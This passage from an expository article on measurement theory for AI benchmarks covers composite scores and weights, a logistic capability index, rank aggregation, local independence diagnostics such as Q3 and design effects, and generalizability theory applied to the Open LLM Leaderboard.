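| 5 | 6.7 | 19% |
| 1 | 14.1 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29.5 | 63% |

With a concentration of 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely, and 23 different models reached first place in at least one trial. Correcting for guessing on just one benchmark with four answer options raises its share of the weight from 16.7% to about 21%. This shift is nearly one standard deviation in the mildest of the four settings, so ordinary scoring decisions are large enough to affect which model ranks first.

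However, the equal-weight leader stayed first in 62% of trials with arbitrary weights, which is a fairly good record against more than 4,500 competitors. The test does not show how far the leader fell in the other trials, so it is evidence about first place but not about whether a model belongs near the top.

The model that ranked first under equal weighting ranked 441st on MATH. Sha and Zhao say that it is far from the best at any individual capability, but they give its rank only on MATH, where 441st is still within the top tenth. A model can have the highest composite score without leading any benchmark if it does well on all of them. Still, anyone who chose this model for mathematics because of its overall rank would have passed over 440 models with better MATH scores.

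They also removed whole benchmarks. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth place and a variant of Qwen2.5-72B replaced it, while nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The overall order changed little. Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs of models in the same order with the number in reverse order, was 0.946, so only about 2.7% of pairs swapped places. Although 1,477 models, or 32%, moved by more than 100 places, that distance is only 2% of the table, and where many models have similar scores, a small change in score is enough to move a model that far.

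Removing more benchmarks had larger effects. With only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which Sha and Zhao chose because they overlap little, about 8% of model pairs changed order and five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. Among sets of four benchmarks, the best (IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro) reversed about 3% of pairs and the worst about 12%. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the weights. But the two effects are hard to compare, because leaving out a benchmark means giving it a weight of zero, and because they report changes of leader in one test and agreement between whole rankings in the other.

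### The best possible compromise between two benchmarks

Better units or weights cannot compensate for benchmarks that rank models differently. Sha and Zhao's limit on composite scores has a simple geometric explanation.

After we standardize the scores, we can draw each benchmark as an arrow of length 1, with the correlation *r* between two benchmarks equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Benchmarks that agree perfectly point the same way, and unrelated ones are at right angles. A weighted sum with positive weights points somewhere between its two benchmarks. If the angle between them is θ, the sum's angles to the two add up to θ, so the larger one is at least θ/2. The lower correlation is therefore at most

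cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ)/2) = √((1 + *r*)/2)

Equal weights reach this limit because they place the sum midway between the two benchmarks. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, the limit is 0.99, so adding their scores loses almost no information.

The argument also applies to scores other than weighted sums. An arrow outside the plane of the two benchmarks still makes angles with them that add up to at least θ, so no single number can do better, even one that uses other benchmarks or individual answers. An elaborate estimate of general ability is subject to the same limit as a plain average.

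Sha and Zhao prove the formula for Pearson correlations, which compare scores, but apply it to Spearman correlations, which compare ranks. The upper limit still holds, because a Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks and the same argument applies to them. But equal weights may no longer reach the limit, because ranking models by the sum of two sets of scores need not give a ranking halfway between the original two. So 0.42 is a valid upper limit for MATH and MuSR in the group where they correlate negatively, but the actual leaderboard average may fall below it.

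### A common scale estimated from the scores

Instead of choosing the exchange rates between benchmarks, we can try to estimate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their equation is

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(slope of *b* × (capability of *m* − difficulty of *b*))

Here σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item, so an AI model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

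We can put benchmarks on a common scale by using models tested on more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the same model scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Its capability is one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. If another model scores 50% on the new benchmark, we can predict that it would score 88% on the old one. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

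The slopes account for differences in units between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI. Averaging percentages would count both gains equally.

The zero and the unit of the capability scale remain arbitrary. The predicted scores do not change if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. These are the changes that an interval scale permits, so the index has equal intervals and a common unit if the equation is right. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes it by assigning scores to two models.

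The equation assumes a common quantity, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities do not really reduce to a single number. They chose the assumption for simplicity and judged it by its results. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variance on average. When they repeatedly left out random benchmarks, the median estimate of progress was 0.54 capability units per year, compared with 0.55 with the full set.

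The equation also implies that a more capable model should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. Additive conjoint measurement, a theory in *Foundations of Measurement*, derives an interval scale from only the order of outcomes that depend on two things, such as a model and a benchmark. It similarly requires, among other things, that the models rank in the same order on every benchmark. The order of Models A and B changes between benchmarks, so if chance cannot explain their scores, no single capability scale can reproduce them.

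Real models also deviate from the pattern, too consistently for noise alone to explain. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better on software than expected from their general index, although their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

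Another weakness is that the method counts whole benchmarks rather than individual questions. It chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared prediction errors, and each benchmark score contributes one error. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would essentially double its weight without changing the questions, so the method does not solve the problem of near-duplicates such as BBH and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI's current version uses Bayesian statistics and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, but it still takes one score per benchmark, so the problem probably remains.

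### Whether the estimated scale has equal intervals

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the index linear and says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Comparing these rates is meaningful only if the scale has equal intervals. If we knew only the order of the models, we could compress the upper part of the scale until the two rates matched, without changing any model's rank.

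Lewis argues that the intervals come from the assumed curve, not from the data. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 80% to 90% represents twice as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, under which the two gains are equal. It fitted the scores about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Their data therefore do not determine how much capability a rise from 80% to 90% represents.

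Both versions also assume that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Lewis doubts this for benchmarks as different as those in the index. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

Lewis concedes that almost any reasonable curve would show the same broad trend, because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks. The risk is greater for conclusions about changes in pace. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and that they concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new models were strongest. The apparent acceleration could partly reflect this change in the tests. He calls the evidence far from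 conclusive, and a real acceleration would also fit it.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Ranks avoid the need for equal intervals and matching units. If we rank the models on each benchmark and average the ranks, changing a benchmark's scores doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. For example, correcting for guessing or switching to log-odds makes no difference, as long as no scores become tied.

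The drawback is that the order of two models can depend on which others are in the table. With only A and B, each has one first place and one second place, so they tie. Now add model G, which scores 50 and 44. It comes last on the first benchmark, but on the second it falls between B and A and pushes A to third. B now leads with an average rank of 1.5 to A's 2. If we add model H instead, with scores of 85 and 30, it falls between A and B on the first benchmark and comes last on the second, so A leads with an average rank of 1.5 to B's 2.

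This matters on a leaderboard that anyone can submit to. Ten slightly different fine-tunes of G would push A down to twelfth on the second benchmark and give it an average rank of 6.5, while B would stay at 1.5. Measuring progress by rank has the same flaw. Lewis illustrates this with a developer that could release one much better model or reach the same level through 100 small upgrades. The top model would be one place above the old leader in the first case and 100 places above it in the second.

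Using ranks also discards the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30 if no other model scores between the two. Near-duplicate benchmarks still count twice.

We could compare models two at a time and favour the one that wins on more benchmarks. Other models then don't affect the comparison, but the results may not form a ranking. If three benchmarks rank three models as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y on two of them, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

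The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some such difficulty is unavoidable with three or more options. If a rule uses only rankings, always produces a complete overall ranking, respects unanimous agreement, and orders each pair without regard to the other options, it must follow one of the rankings and ignore the rest. For a leaderboard, that would mean using a single benchmark.

Arrow's result does not apply if we leave some pairs of models unranked. A model that beats another on every benchmark ranks above it whatever the units, the positive weights or the other models in the table. If six benchmarks were unrelated, this comparison would rank only 3% of pairs. If scores are normally distributed and any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7, roughly what v2's effective dimensionality implies, it ranks about 45%. The share would be smaller among models of similar overall strength,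 which are often the ones people want to choose between.

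## Local independence between test items

Local independence rules out repetition and less obvious kinds of overlap between test items. Such overlap can make a score seem to rest on more evidence than it does. Suppose a model solves 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, but the benchmark consists of 100 questions, each repeated ten times. The result then rests on 100 separate pieces of evidence rather than the 1,000 it seems to have.

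### The product formula

Items are locally independent if, among models with the same latent ability, the probability of any pattern of answers is the product of the probabilities of the single answers:

P(all *n* answers | ability) = P(answer 1 | ability) × P(answer 2 | ability) × … × P(answer *n* | ability)

If a structure has several latent abilities, "ability" here means all of them together. Suppose that models at one level of ability each have a 70% chance of solving each of two items. Under local independence, 49% of these models solve both. If 60% do, a model that solved the first item has an 86% chance of solving the second, rather than 70%, so knowing its first answer helps predict its second even when its ability is known.

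Local independence requires answers to be unrelated among models of the same ability, not across all models. Suppose half the models are weak, with a 30% chance of solving each of two items, and half are strong, with a 90% chance. Overall, 60% solve each item. If the answers were unrelated across all models, 36% would solve both, but 45% do, because a model that solves the first item is more likely to be strong and so more likely to solve the second. Within each half the answers are unrelated, so local independence holds. Some correlation across all models should be expected, because items without it would have no ability in common to measure.

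The product formula for local independence applies to test items, which are the columns of the response matrix. If two fine-tunes of one base model make the same mistakes, the dependence is between models, which are the rows, and is a separate issue.

### Why a test needs a restricted structure

In 1981, Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved that for any set of right-or-wrong variables with a joint distribution, there is a hidden variable that makes them independent. This variable can be a number assigned to each possible pattern of answers, like the numbers 1 to 4 we gave models S, Q, R and P.

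A latent variable that only labels each response pattern explains nothing, because it doesn't predict any new answers. But its existence means that local independence alone cannot be false. We can test local independence only after restricting the latent structure, for example to a single ability whose increase never lowers the chance of success, or to one general and six specific abilities.

The test then applies to local independence and the assumed structure together. If two items remain correlated, we can either conclude that they overlap or add another ability to the structure, and the data may fit both descriptions equally well. In the invented table, the two sums are dependent if we assume one ability but independent if we assume two.

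### Where the dependence comes from

Reading benchmarks often ask several questions about the same passage. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a critique of the usual confidence intervals for small evaluations, points out that models probably find some passages easier than others. Local independence can still hold if each passage is equally hard for all models of the same ability, because the passage's difficulty is then part of the difficulty of its questions. It fails if one model misreads a passage that an equally able model understands, because the misreading makes all of that model's answers about the passage less likely to be correct.

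Templates have a similar effect. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each grade-school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on it and found that templates explained about three quarters of the variance in the model's success on individual variants. With only one model, we can't tell how much of this is because some templates are harder for all models.

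Near-duplicates can also be hard to see from a benchmark's labels. The 250 templates in Qiu's data come from 100 original questions, each rewritten at two or three levels of difficulty. Qiu first divided the templates into two sets within each level, and found that 28 to 37 original questions had versions in both.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looked for questions with overlapping wording. It converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Every benchmark had a value above 0.6, so the questions cluster. But similar wording does not imply correlated answers. For example, a model's mistakes on a hundred almost identical addition problems may be unrelated.

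Answer format can make a model's results on different items related even when their content is not. If scoring software cannot read the way a model writes its final answer, it marks many correct answers wrong, as happened with MATH on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A model may also favour one of the options in multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which affects its results across those items.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the leaderboard's BBH data. The correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items in the BBH task Web of Lies and "No" for the other 128. BgGPT solved all the "Yes" items and none of the "No" items, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% make them seem equally able on this task, yet from one correct answer by either model we can infer its results on the other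 249 items. A model that always answered "Yes" would have produced BgGPT's results, although the data do not include the models' actual answers.

Leaked questions can also cause local dependence. Jiang and colleagues, who argue for publishing item-level data, list leakage, formatting artefacts and quirks of the answer key as factors that could produce score differences unrelated to the intended capability. Suppose 50 questions leak, and among models of equal ability, a tenth train on them and always solve them, while the rest have a 50% chance on each. Any two leaked questions then have a correlation of only 0.09 among these models, yet each contaminated model gains about 25 correct answers.

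### How a hidden trait adds to the covariances

Hardy and colleagues show algebraically what happens when the structure omits something that affects several items. One of their examples is format adherence, a model's tendency to answer in the required form. With this trait included, the equation for an item becomes

strength of response = item constant + loading × ability + format loading × format adherence + item noise

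Suppose format adherence is unrelated to ability. To find the covariance between items *a* and *b*, we multiply their deviations from average and take the mean over models. The constants drop out because they do not vary, and the noise terms drop out because they are unrelated to everything else. Two terms remain:

covariance = (loading of *a* × loading of *b* × variance of ability) + (format loading of *a* × format loading of *b* × variance of format adherence)

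If two items each have a loading of 0.6 on ability and 0.5 on format adherence, and each trait has a variance of 1, the covariance between the items' strengths is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. A structure that contains only ability omits the 0.25 due to format adherence. If the strengths also have a variance of 1, their correlation among models of equal ability is 0.25 / (1 − 0.36), or 0.39, instead of the 0 that local independence requires.

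The second term appears for every pair of items that the trait affects, so one omitted trait can create thousands of residual correlations. Adding more items of the same kind does not average out the trait's effect, because format adherence pushes all of a model's answers in the same direction.

A trait can also raise scores on some items and lower them on others. A tendency to answer "Yes" has a positive loading on items where "Yes" is correct and a negative loading where "No" is. Two items with the same correct answer then have a positive residual correlation, while two with different correct answers have a negative one. If the test has as many "Yes" items as "No" items, the effects largely cancel in the total. This is why BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have almost the same score on Web of Lies, even though local independence fails there about as badly as it can.

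An omitted trait can also leave no residual correlation. Suppose every item on a benchmark has a loading of 0.6 on the intended ability and 0.5 on format adherence, and the two traits are uncorrelated. A single factor with a loading of about 0.78 then reproduces every covariance between items, because 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 ≈ 0.78². The items pass any test of local independence, even though the factor that explains them is partly format adherence.

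### How many items a dependent test is worth

If *m* items have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, since they see the same increase in variance when they interview several people from each household. Dividing *m* by the design effect gives the effective number of items.

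Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items in 100 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within groups and none between them. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the benchmark is only as precise as one with about 270 independent items. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 3.0, and a 95% interval widens from about ±3 points to ±6.

Adding items to each group would hardly help. However many items each group had, the effective number of items for 100 groups could not exceed 100/0.3, or about 333. Doubling the number of groups, by contrast, would double the effective number to 540. The groups here are like the paragraphs in Stout's reading test. The total score still becomes more accurate as the test grows, but more slowly than it would if the items were independent.

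Qiu checked how well the formula predicts real results. The standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent should have contained the score on the full set of problems 95% of the time, but did so only 51%.

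The estimated correlation within templates was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates are only about as informative as 13 independent problems. The simple formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but the observed factor was 3.5. The observed factor is larger because a sample of 100 templates includes much of the available supply, so its results vary unusually little. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted a factor of 3.49 from separate data and measured 3.52.

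Grouping can also have a much smaller effect than this. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. For a typical system, the correlation between results on tasks from the same repository was 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the full set.

When Qiu accounted for how hard each task was for other systems, the typical correlation fell to 0.012. Most of the repository effect therefore came from shared difficulty, which does not violate local independence. When we compare two models on the same items, a repository's difficulty largely cancels out because it lowers both scores, but one model's special familiarity with a repository does not cancel out.

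The usual remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat the group as the unit of evidence. Miller recommended them for language-model evaluations in 2024, but they need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups. With tasks from two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 53% of the time. With a single repository, they never did, because one group contains no information about how groups differ. Intervals based on the correlation in earlier systems' results contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

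MMLU shows how clustering can change a conclusion. Paquin and Jain note that its questions were written in blocks by subject, and they put the effective sample size closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions. They tested whether nine features of a question's wording affected difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects. Five did when the researchers treated questions as independent, two did when they used clustered standard errors, and only one, the density of named entities, did under the strictest method.

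The effective sample size is probably larger than 57, the number of subjects, because it would be that small only if all questions in a subject behaved identically. Subject explains about 14% of the variation in difficulty. If subjects were equal in size, a correlation of 0.14 between questions in the same subject would make the 14,042 questions worth about 400 independent ones. This estimate applies to Paquin and Jain's analysis of difficulty, not directly to the precision of a model's MMLU score.

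Dependence between test items matters when people use a model's score to estimate its performance on other questions or to infer an ability. It doesn't change the model's accuracy on the items in the test. A model that solves 700 of 1,000 items has solved 70% of them, however closely the items are related, so someone who cares only about those 1,000 tasks needs no correction.

### Detecting dependence with Q3

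The most common check for local independence is Yen's Q3. We first fit a structure, such as the two-parameter model, and calculate each AI model's predicted chance of solving each item. The residual is the observed score, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus this prediction. If the predicted chance is 70%, a correct answer has a residual of 0.3 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.7. Q3 is the correlation between the residuals of two items across all AI models.

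Even when local independence holds, Q3 is expected to be slightly negative on average. We estimate ability from the same answers, so a model's positive residuals must roughly balance its negative ones. With *k* similar items, the average Q3 is about −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.03 for 30 items. Researchers therefore often compare each pair's Q3 with the average rather than with zero.

Another solution is to estimate ability without the two items being examined. This has the opposite problem, because errors in the estimated ability affect both residuals in the same way and create a positive correlation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which examines criteria for grading AI answers, deals with this by simulating data in which local independence holds exactly. It flags a pair only if the pair's Q3 is more extreme than 95% of the simulated values.

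*The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies the method to university grades, calls a low Q3 a necessary but not sufficient condition for local independence. If the Q3 between two courses is positive and too high, it merges them into one and recalculates. A benchmark could similarly treat all the questions on one passage as a single item worth several marks.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for local independence. It reports Q3 for five older benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, calculated from about 3,500 to 4,700 models for each.

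| Benchmark | Average Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and attribute the exceptions to shared templates or topics. The results make widespread strong dependence within these benchmarks unlikely. However, the researchers had already removed items that nearly every model solved and items that hardly correlated with the total score. Fitting the abilities also forces the averages close to zero, which makes them weak evidence.

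Even a small share of dependent pairs can greatly reduce a benchmark's precision. In the example with 100 groups of ten, only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs of items, or 0.9%, come from the same group. The average correlation over all pairs is only 0.0027, yet the effective number of items is almost three quarters lower than the actual number. The dependent pairs in HellaSwag or ARC may not form such groups, but a figure of 1% does not show that the loss of precision is negligible.

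### Modification indices and expected changes

Hardy and colleagues used a different diagnostic, the modification index, which comes from factor analysis. Each of their structures fixes the residual correlation between every pair of items at zero. The index estimates how much a structure's misfit, measured by a chi-squared statistic, would fall if we removed this restriction for one pair. If the restriction is correct, the index exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

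The expected parameter change estimates what the residual correlation would be if it were not fixed at zero. It is positive when the structure underpredicts the correlation between two items and negative when the structure overpredicts it. For example, if two items have general loadings of 0.5 and 0.4, the structure predicts a correlation of 0.20. The expected change is then roughly 0.15 if the observed correlation is 0.35, and roughly −0.15 if it is 0.05.

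Both diagnostics locate a misfit without identifying its cause. Hardy and colleagues stress that a large index does not show that two items are redundant. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) faced the same difficulty in explaining residual correlations between whole benchmarks. It attributes a positive correlation between IFEval and a mathematics benchmark to the fact that both require models to handle technical notation such as LaTeX. It calls another, between GPQA and MuSR, "somewhat puzzling" and suggests that GPQA's expert knowledge and MuSR's long stories both require a model to keep track of a lot of context. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations cannot confirm them.

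In an experiment, Luo and colleagues gave 18 models the same multiple-choice questions with the same labelled options. They chose each model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave either to the labels, such as "(B)", or to the full text of the options. Items whose correct options had the same label clustered more strongly under label scoring. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect clustering), the difference was 0.06 without the weakest model and 0.09 with it. Since the questions did not change, the scoring method must have caused this part of the dependence.

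When the researchers reassigned the labels, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19% of the time, so a preference for certain letters does not seem to be the whole explanation.

Correcting for the dependence is harder than finding it. In the BBH data, Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers. A version of Phi-3 had solved 3,253 of the 5,761 items, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had solved 3,239. When scores included the estimated effect of this tendency, the Phi-3 model ranked 396th of 1,348 and the DeepSeek-R1 model 344th. Removing the effect moved the Phi-3 model down to 814th and the DeepSeek-R1 model up to 97th.

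The second ranking may not be the true one. When the researchers made a similar correction to label scoring in their experiment, the correlation between the label-based ranking and a ranking based on the text of the options fell from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 models. The correction may have removed some real ability along with the effect of the labels.

### Residual dependence in all six structures

Hardy and colleagues applied modification indices to the six structures they had fitted to v2. All six showed residual dependence between items, and they generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related.

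The main exception was the relation between MuSR and IFEval, which the structures overpredicted most. Models that followed instructions well were less likely to do well on MuSR's reasoning problems than the structures implied. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some training practices improve instruction-following at the expense of flexible reasoning. The residuals also fit another explanation, that this training changes how models handle MuSR's multiple-choice format without affecting their reasoning.

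Statistical significance again means little, because with about 3,000 models in each sample, a residual correlation of about 0.06 is significant for items that half the models solve. A sample of 30 items also contains 435 pairs, so we would expect about 22 significant results by chance even if local independence held perfectly.

However, the bifactor structure's predicted correlations have a typical error of 0.11, which seems too large to come from sampling error alone. With 3,000 independent models, sampling error would be only about 0.03 for items that half the models solve, and 0.05 for items as hard as the average MATH problem. The true sampling error is larger than these figures because many of the models are related.

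Misspecified factors are a more likely explanation. The bifactor structure has no separate factor for skill at a single BBH task, for a tendency to answer "Yes", or for anything that only some benchmarks share. Luo and colleagues found that even after allowing each model to do better or worse on each combination of task and correct answer, adding two more dimensions improved predictions of held-out BBH answers, lowering log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332.

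The sampling method also makes near-duplicate items an unlikely cause. If a sample includes five of MMLU-Pro's 11,864 items, a particular pair will appear together about once in seven million samples, and Hardy and colleagues drew 400. Their method can detect influences that affect many items, but it would almost never detect two versions of the same question. The results are thus good evidence that the six structures omit something substantial, but they provide little information about how many of v2's items are redundant.

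Calling the omission a missing factor or local dependence is partly a matter of terminology, since the hidden-trait equation describes both. If the hidden trait is a real skill, such as keeping track of a long story, it may deserve its own score. If it is a tendency to choose "Yes" or to write answers that the software cannot read, the benchmark's designers should change the questions or the marking.

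## How submitters, tuning and test conditions enter the scores

Developers decide how hard to train a model to answer in a required format, and the people who run a benchmark decide how strictly to mark deviations from it. Choices like these create ecosystem noise, because they change scores even when the capability the benchmark is meant to measure stays the same.

Whether a difference counts as noise depends on the question. Suppose a contributor with an unusually good training recipe submits versions of Llama that beat other people's versions of Qwen. The recipe's effect is signal for someone choosing a model to download, because they get the benefit of it. It is noise for someone who wants to know whether Llama is the better architecture, because the next Llama model they try will probably come from a different recipe. A researcher comparing recipes needs to discount the effect of the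 architecture instead. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend separate evaluations for architectures and for training methods.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory turns this idea into a calculation. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. Cronbach's alpha gives a test a single reliability, whereas generalizability theory gives a separate one for each decision people might base on the scores.

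To start the analysis, we identify the object of measurement, which is whatever we want to rank or score, and the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the students taking a writing exam as the object of measurement and the tasks and raters as facets. The particular tasks and raters matter only as samples from a larger pool.

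A facet can affect scores in two ways. Suppose model X scores 60 with one prompt and 50 with another, while model Y scores 55 and 45. The second prompt lowers both scores by 10 points, which is a main effect of the prompt, and X leads by 5 points with either prompt. Suppose instead that X scores 60 and 45, while Y scores 55 and 50. The second prompt then lowers X's score by 15 points but Y's by only 5, which is an interaction between model and prompt, and X leads with the first prompt but Y leads with the second.

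Researchers first estimate how much variance each main effect and interaction contributes. They then calculate the reliability of a particular decision:

reliability = variance of the object of measurement / (variance of the object of measurement + error variance)

For a ranking, the error variance includes the interactions between models and facets such as the prompt, each divided by the number of conditions averaged over. It excludes the facets' main effects. If the variance between models is 20 and the variance of the model-prompt interaction is 10, a ranking from one prompt has a reliability of 20/30, or 0.67. Averaging over five prompts raises this to 20/22, or 0.91.

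Main effects matter for a claim about an absolute level, such as "this model solves 60% of such problems". If the prompts also have a main effect with a variance of 20, the reliability of a score from one prompt is only 20/50, or 0.4.

### Where the variance on the leaderboard comes from

Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to v2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the scores of 4,281 submissions on all six benchmarks. Their four facets are the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture (the base model's family and generation) and the deployment type. Deployment type covers how the submitter tuned the model, whether it uses a chat template, whether it combines several models, and its numerical precision.

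| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 12.2 |
| Contributor | 9% | 5.5 |
| Architecture | 4% | 3.8 |
| Deployment type | 2% | 2.6 |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 15% | 7.2 |
| Other interactions | 12% | 6.6 |
| Residual | 15% | 7.2 |

The largest share, 43%, reflects differences in benchmark difficulty. These differences cannot change the ranking of models scored on the same six benchmarks, because a hard benchmark lowers every model's average by the same amount. They would matter if developers could choose which benchmarks to report.

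Hardy and colleagues say the contributor accounts for about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, but that figure is a share of all the variance, including the variance from benchmark difficulty. Excluding benchmark difficulty, the contributor accounts for 15% of the remaining variance, the architecture for 7% and the deployment type for 3%.

Deployment type has a small effect on a model's overall score but a larger effect on which benchmarks it does well on. The interaction between deployment type and benchmark accounts for 4.9% of the variance, more than twice the share for deployment type's main effect. Tuning that raises IFEval scores but lowers MuSR scores would produce this pattern.

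Hardy and colleagues built the contributor facet from the name of the Hugging Face account, whether the base model behind the submission had been removed, and whether the submission itself was still available. One account can therefore count as several contributors. The removal and availability labels could affect the contributor's share if people tend to withdraw poor or badly documented models, but the share was 13.8% both with the combined labels and when the researchers grouped submissions by account alone.

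Those two figures are higher than 9% because they come from simpler statistical models without interactions. In these models, the contributor accounted for 14% to 16% of the variance and the architecture for 9% to 11%, depending on how finely the researchers divided the categories. When they controlled for model size, the contributor still accounted for more than the architecture, but the gap was smaller (7.8% versus 6.3%).

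A Bayesian version of the analysis put the contributor's share between 3% and 13% and the architecture's between 2% and 10%. The contributor's share is larger in every estimate, but the ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain which is really larger. Hardy and colleagues also say that the contributor's share consistently exceeds those of architecture and deployment type combined. However, in one of their three sets of categories, the contributor's share is 13.8% and the combined share is 13.9%.

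### Reliable for submissions, unreliable for architectures

We can calculate how well the leaderboard supports different decisions by applying the standard formula to the variance shares from Hardy and colleagues. The following calculation is our own.

If we want to rank submissions, everything that makes one submission better than another across benchmarks is signal. That includes the contributor, the architecture, the deployment type and their interactions with one another, which together account for 27.2% of the variance. The error consists of the interactions that involve the benchmark (14.8%) and the residual (15.0%). Because the composite averages six benchmarks, we divide their 29.8% total by six, which gives 5.0%. The reliability is 27.2 / (27.2 + 5.0), or 0.85.

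If we want to rank architectures and have one submission for each, only the 4.2% due to architecture is signal. The other 23.0% that made submissions differ is noise, and averaging over benchmarks doesn't reduce it, because all six of a submission's scores come from the same contributor and the same kind of tuning.

| Decision | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank submissions | 27.2 | 5.0 | 0.85 |
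| Rank contributors from one submission each | 8.6 | 23.6 | 0.27 |
| Rank architectures from one submission each | 4.2 | 28.0 | 0.13 |
| Rank architectures from 30 submissions each | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.75 |

The last row assumes that the 30 submissions come from different contributors and use different types of deployment. Adding benchmarks would help far less. Even with an unlimited number of them, ranking architectures from one submission each would have a reliability of only 4.2/27.2, or 0.15.

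These figures are approximate. If the architecture's share is between 2% and 10%, the reliability given as 0.13 could be anywhere from 0.06 to about 0.3. The reliability of 0.85 for submissions applies to the whole leaderboard. Among models that differ half as much in overall quality, the signal variance would be a quarter as large, and the same error would reduce the reliability to 0.58.

The paper's formula also does not make clear whether to divide the residual by six. Dividing is correct if the residual varies independently across the six benchmarks. But the decomposition has no separate term for the individual submission, so if a contributor submits two similar models and one is better on every benchmark, the difference goes into the residual and does not average out. If the whole residual consisted of such differences, the reliability would be 0.94 for submissions and 0.09 for architectures.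 If it came instead from mistakes affecting all six of a submission's scores, such as a wrong setting, the reliability for submissions would fall to 0.61. Either way, the leaderboard ranks submissions far more reliably than architectures.

### The software around an agent

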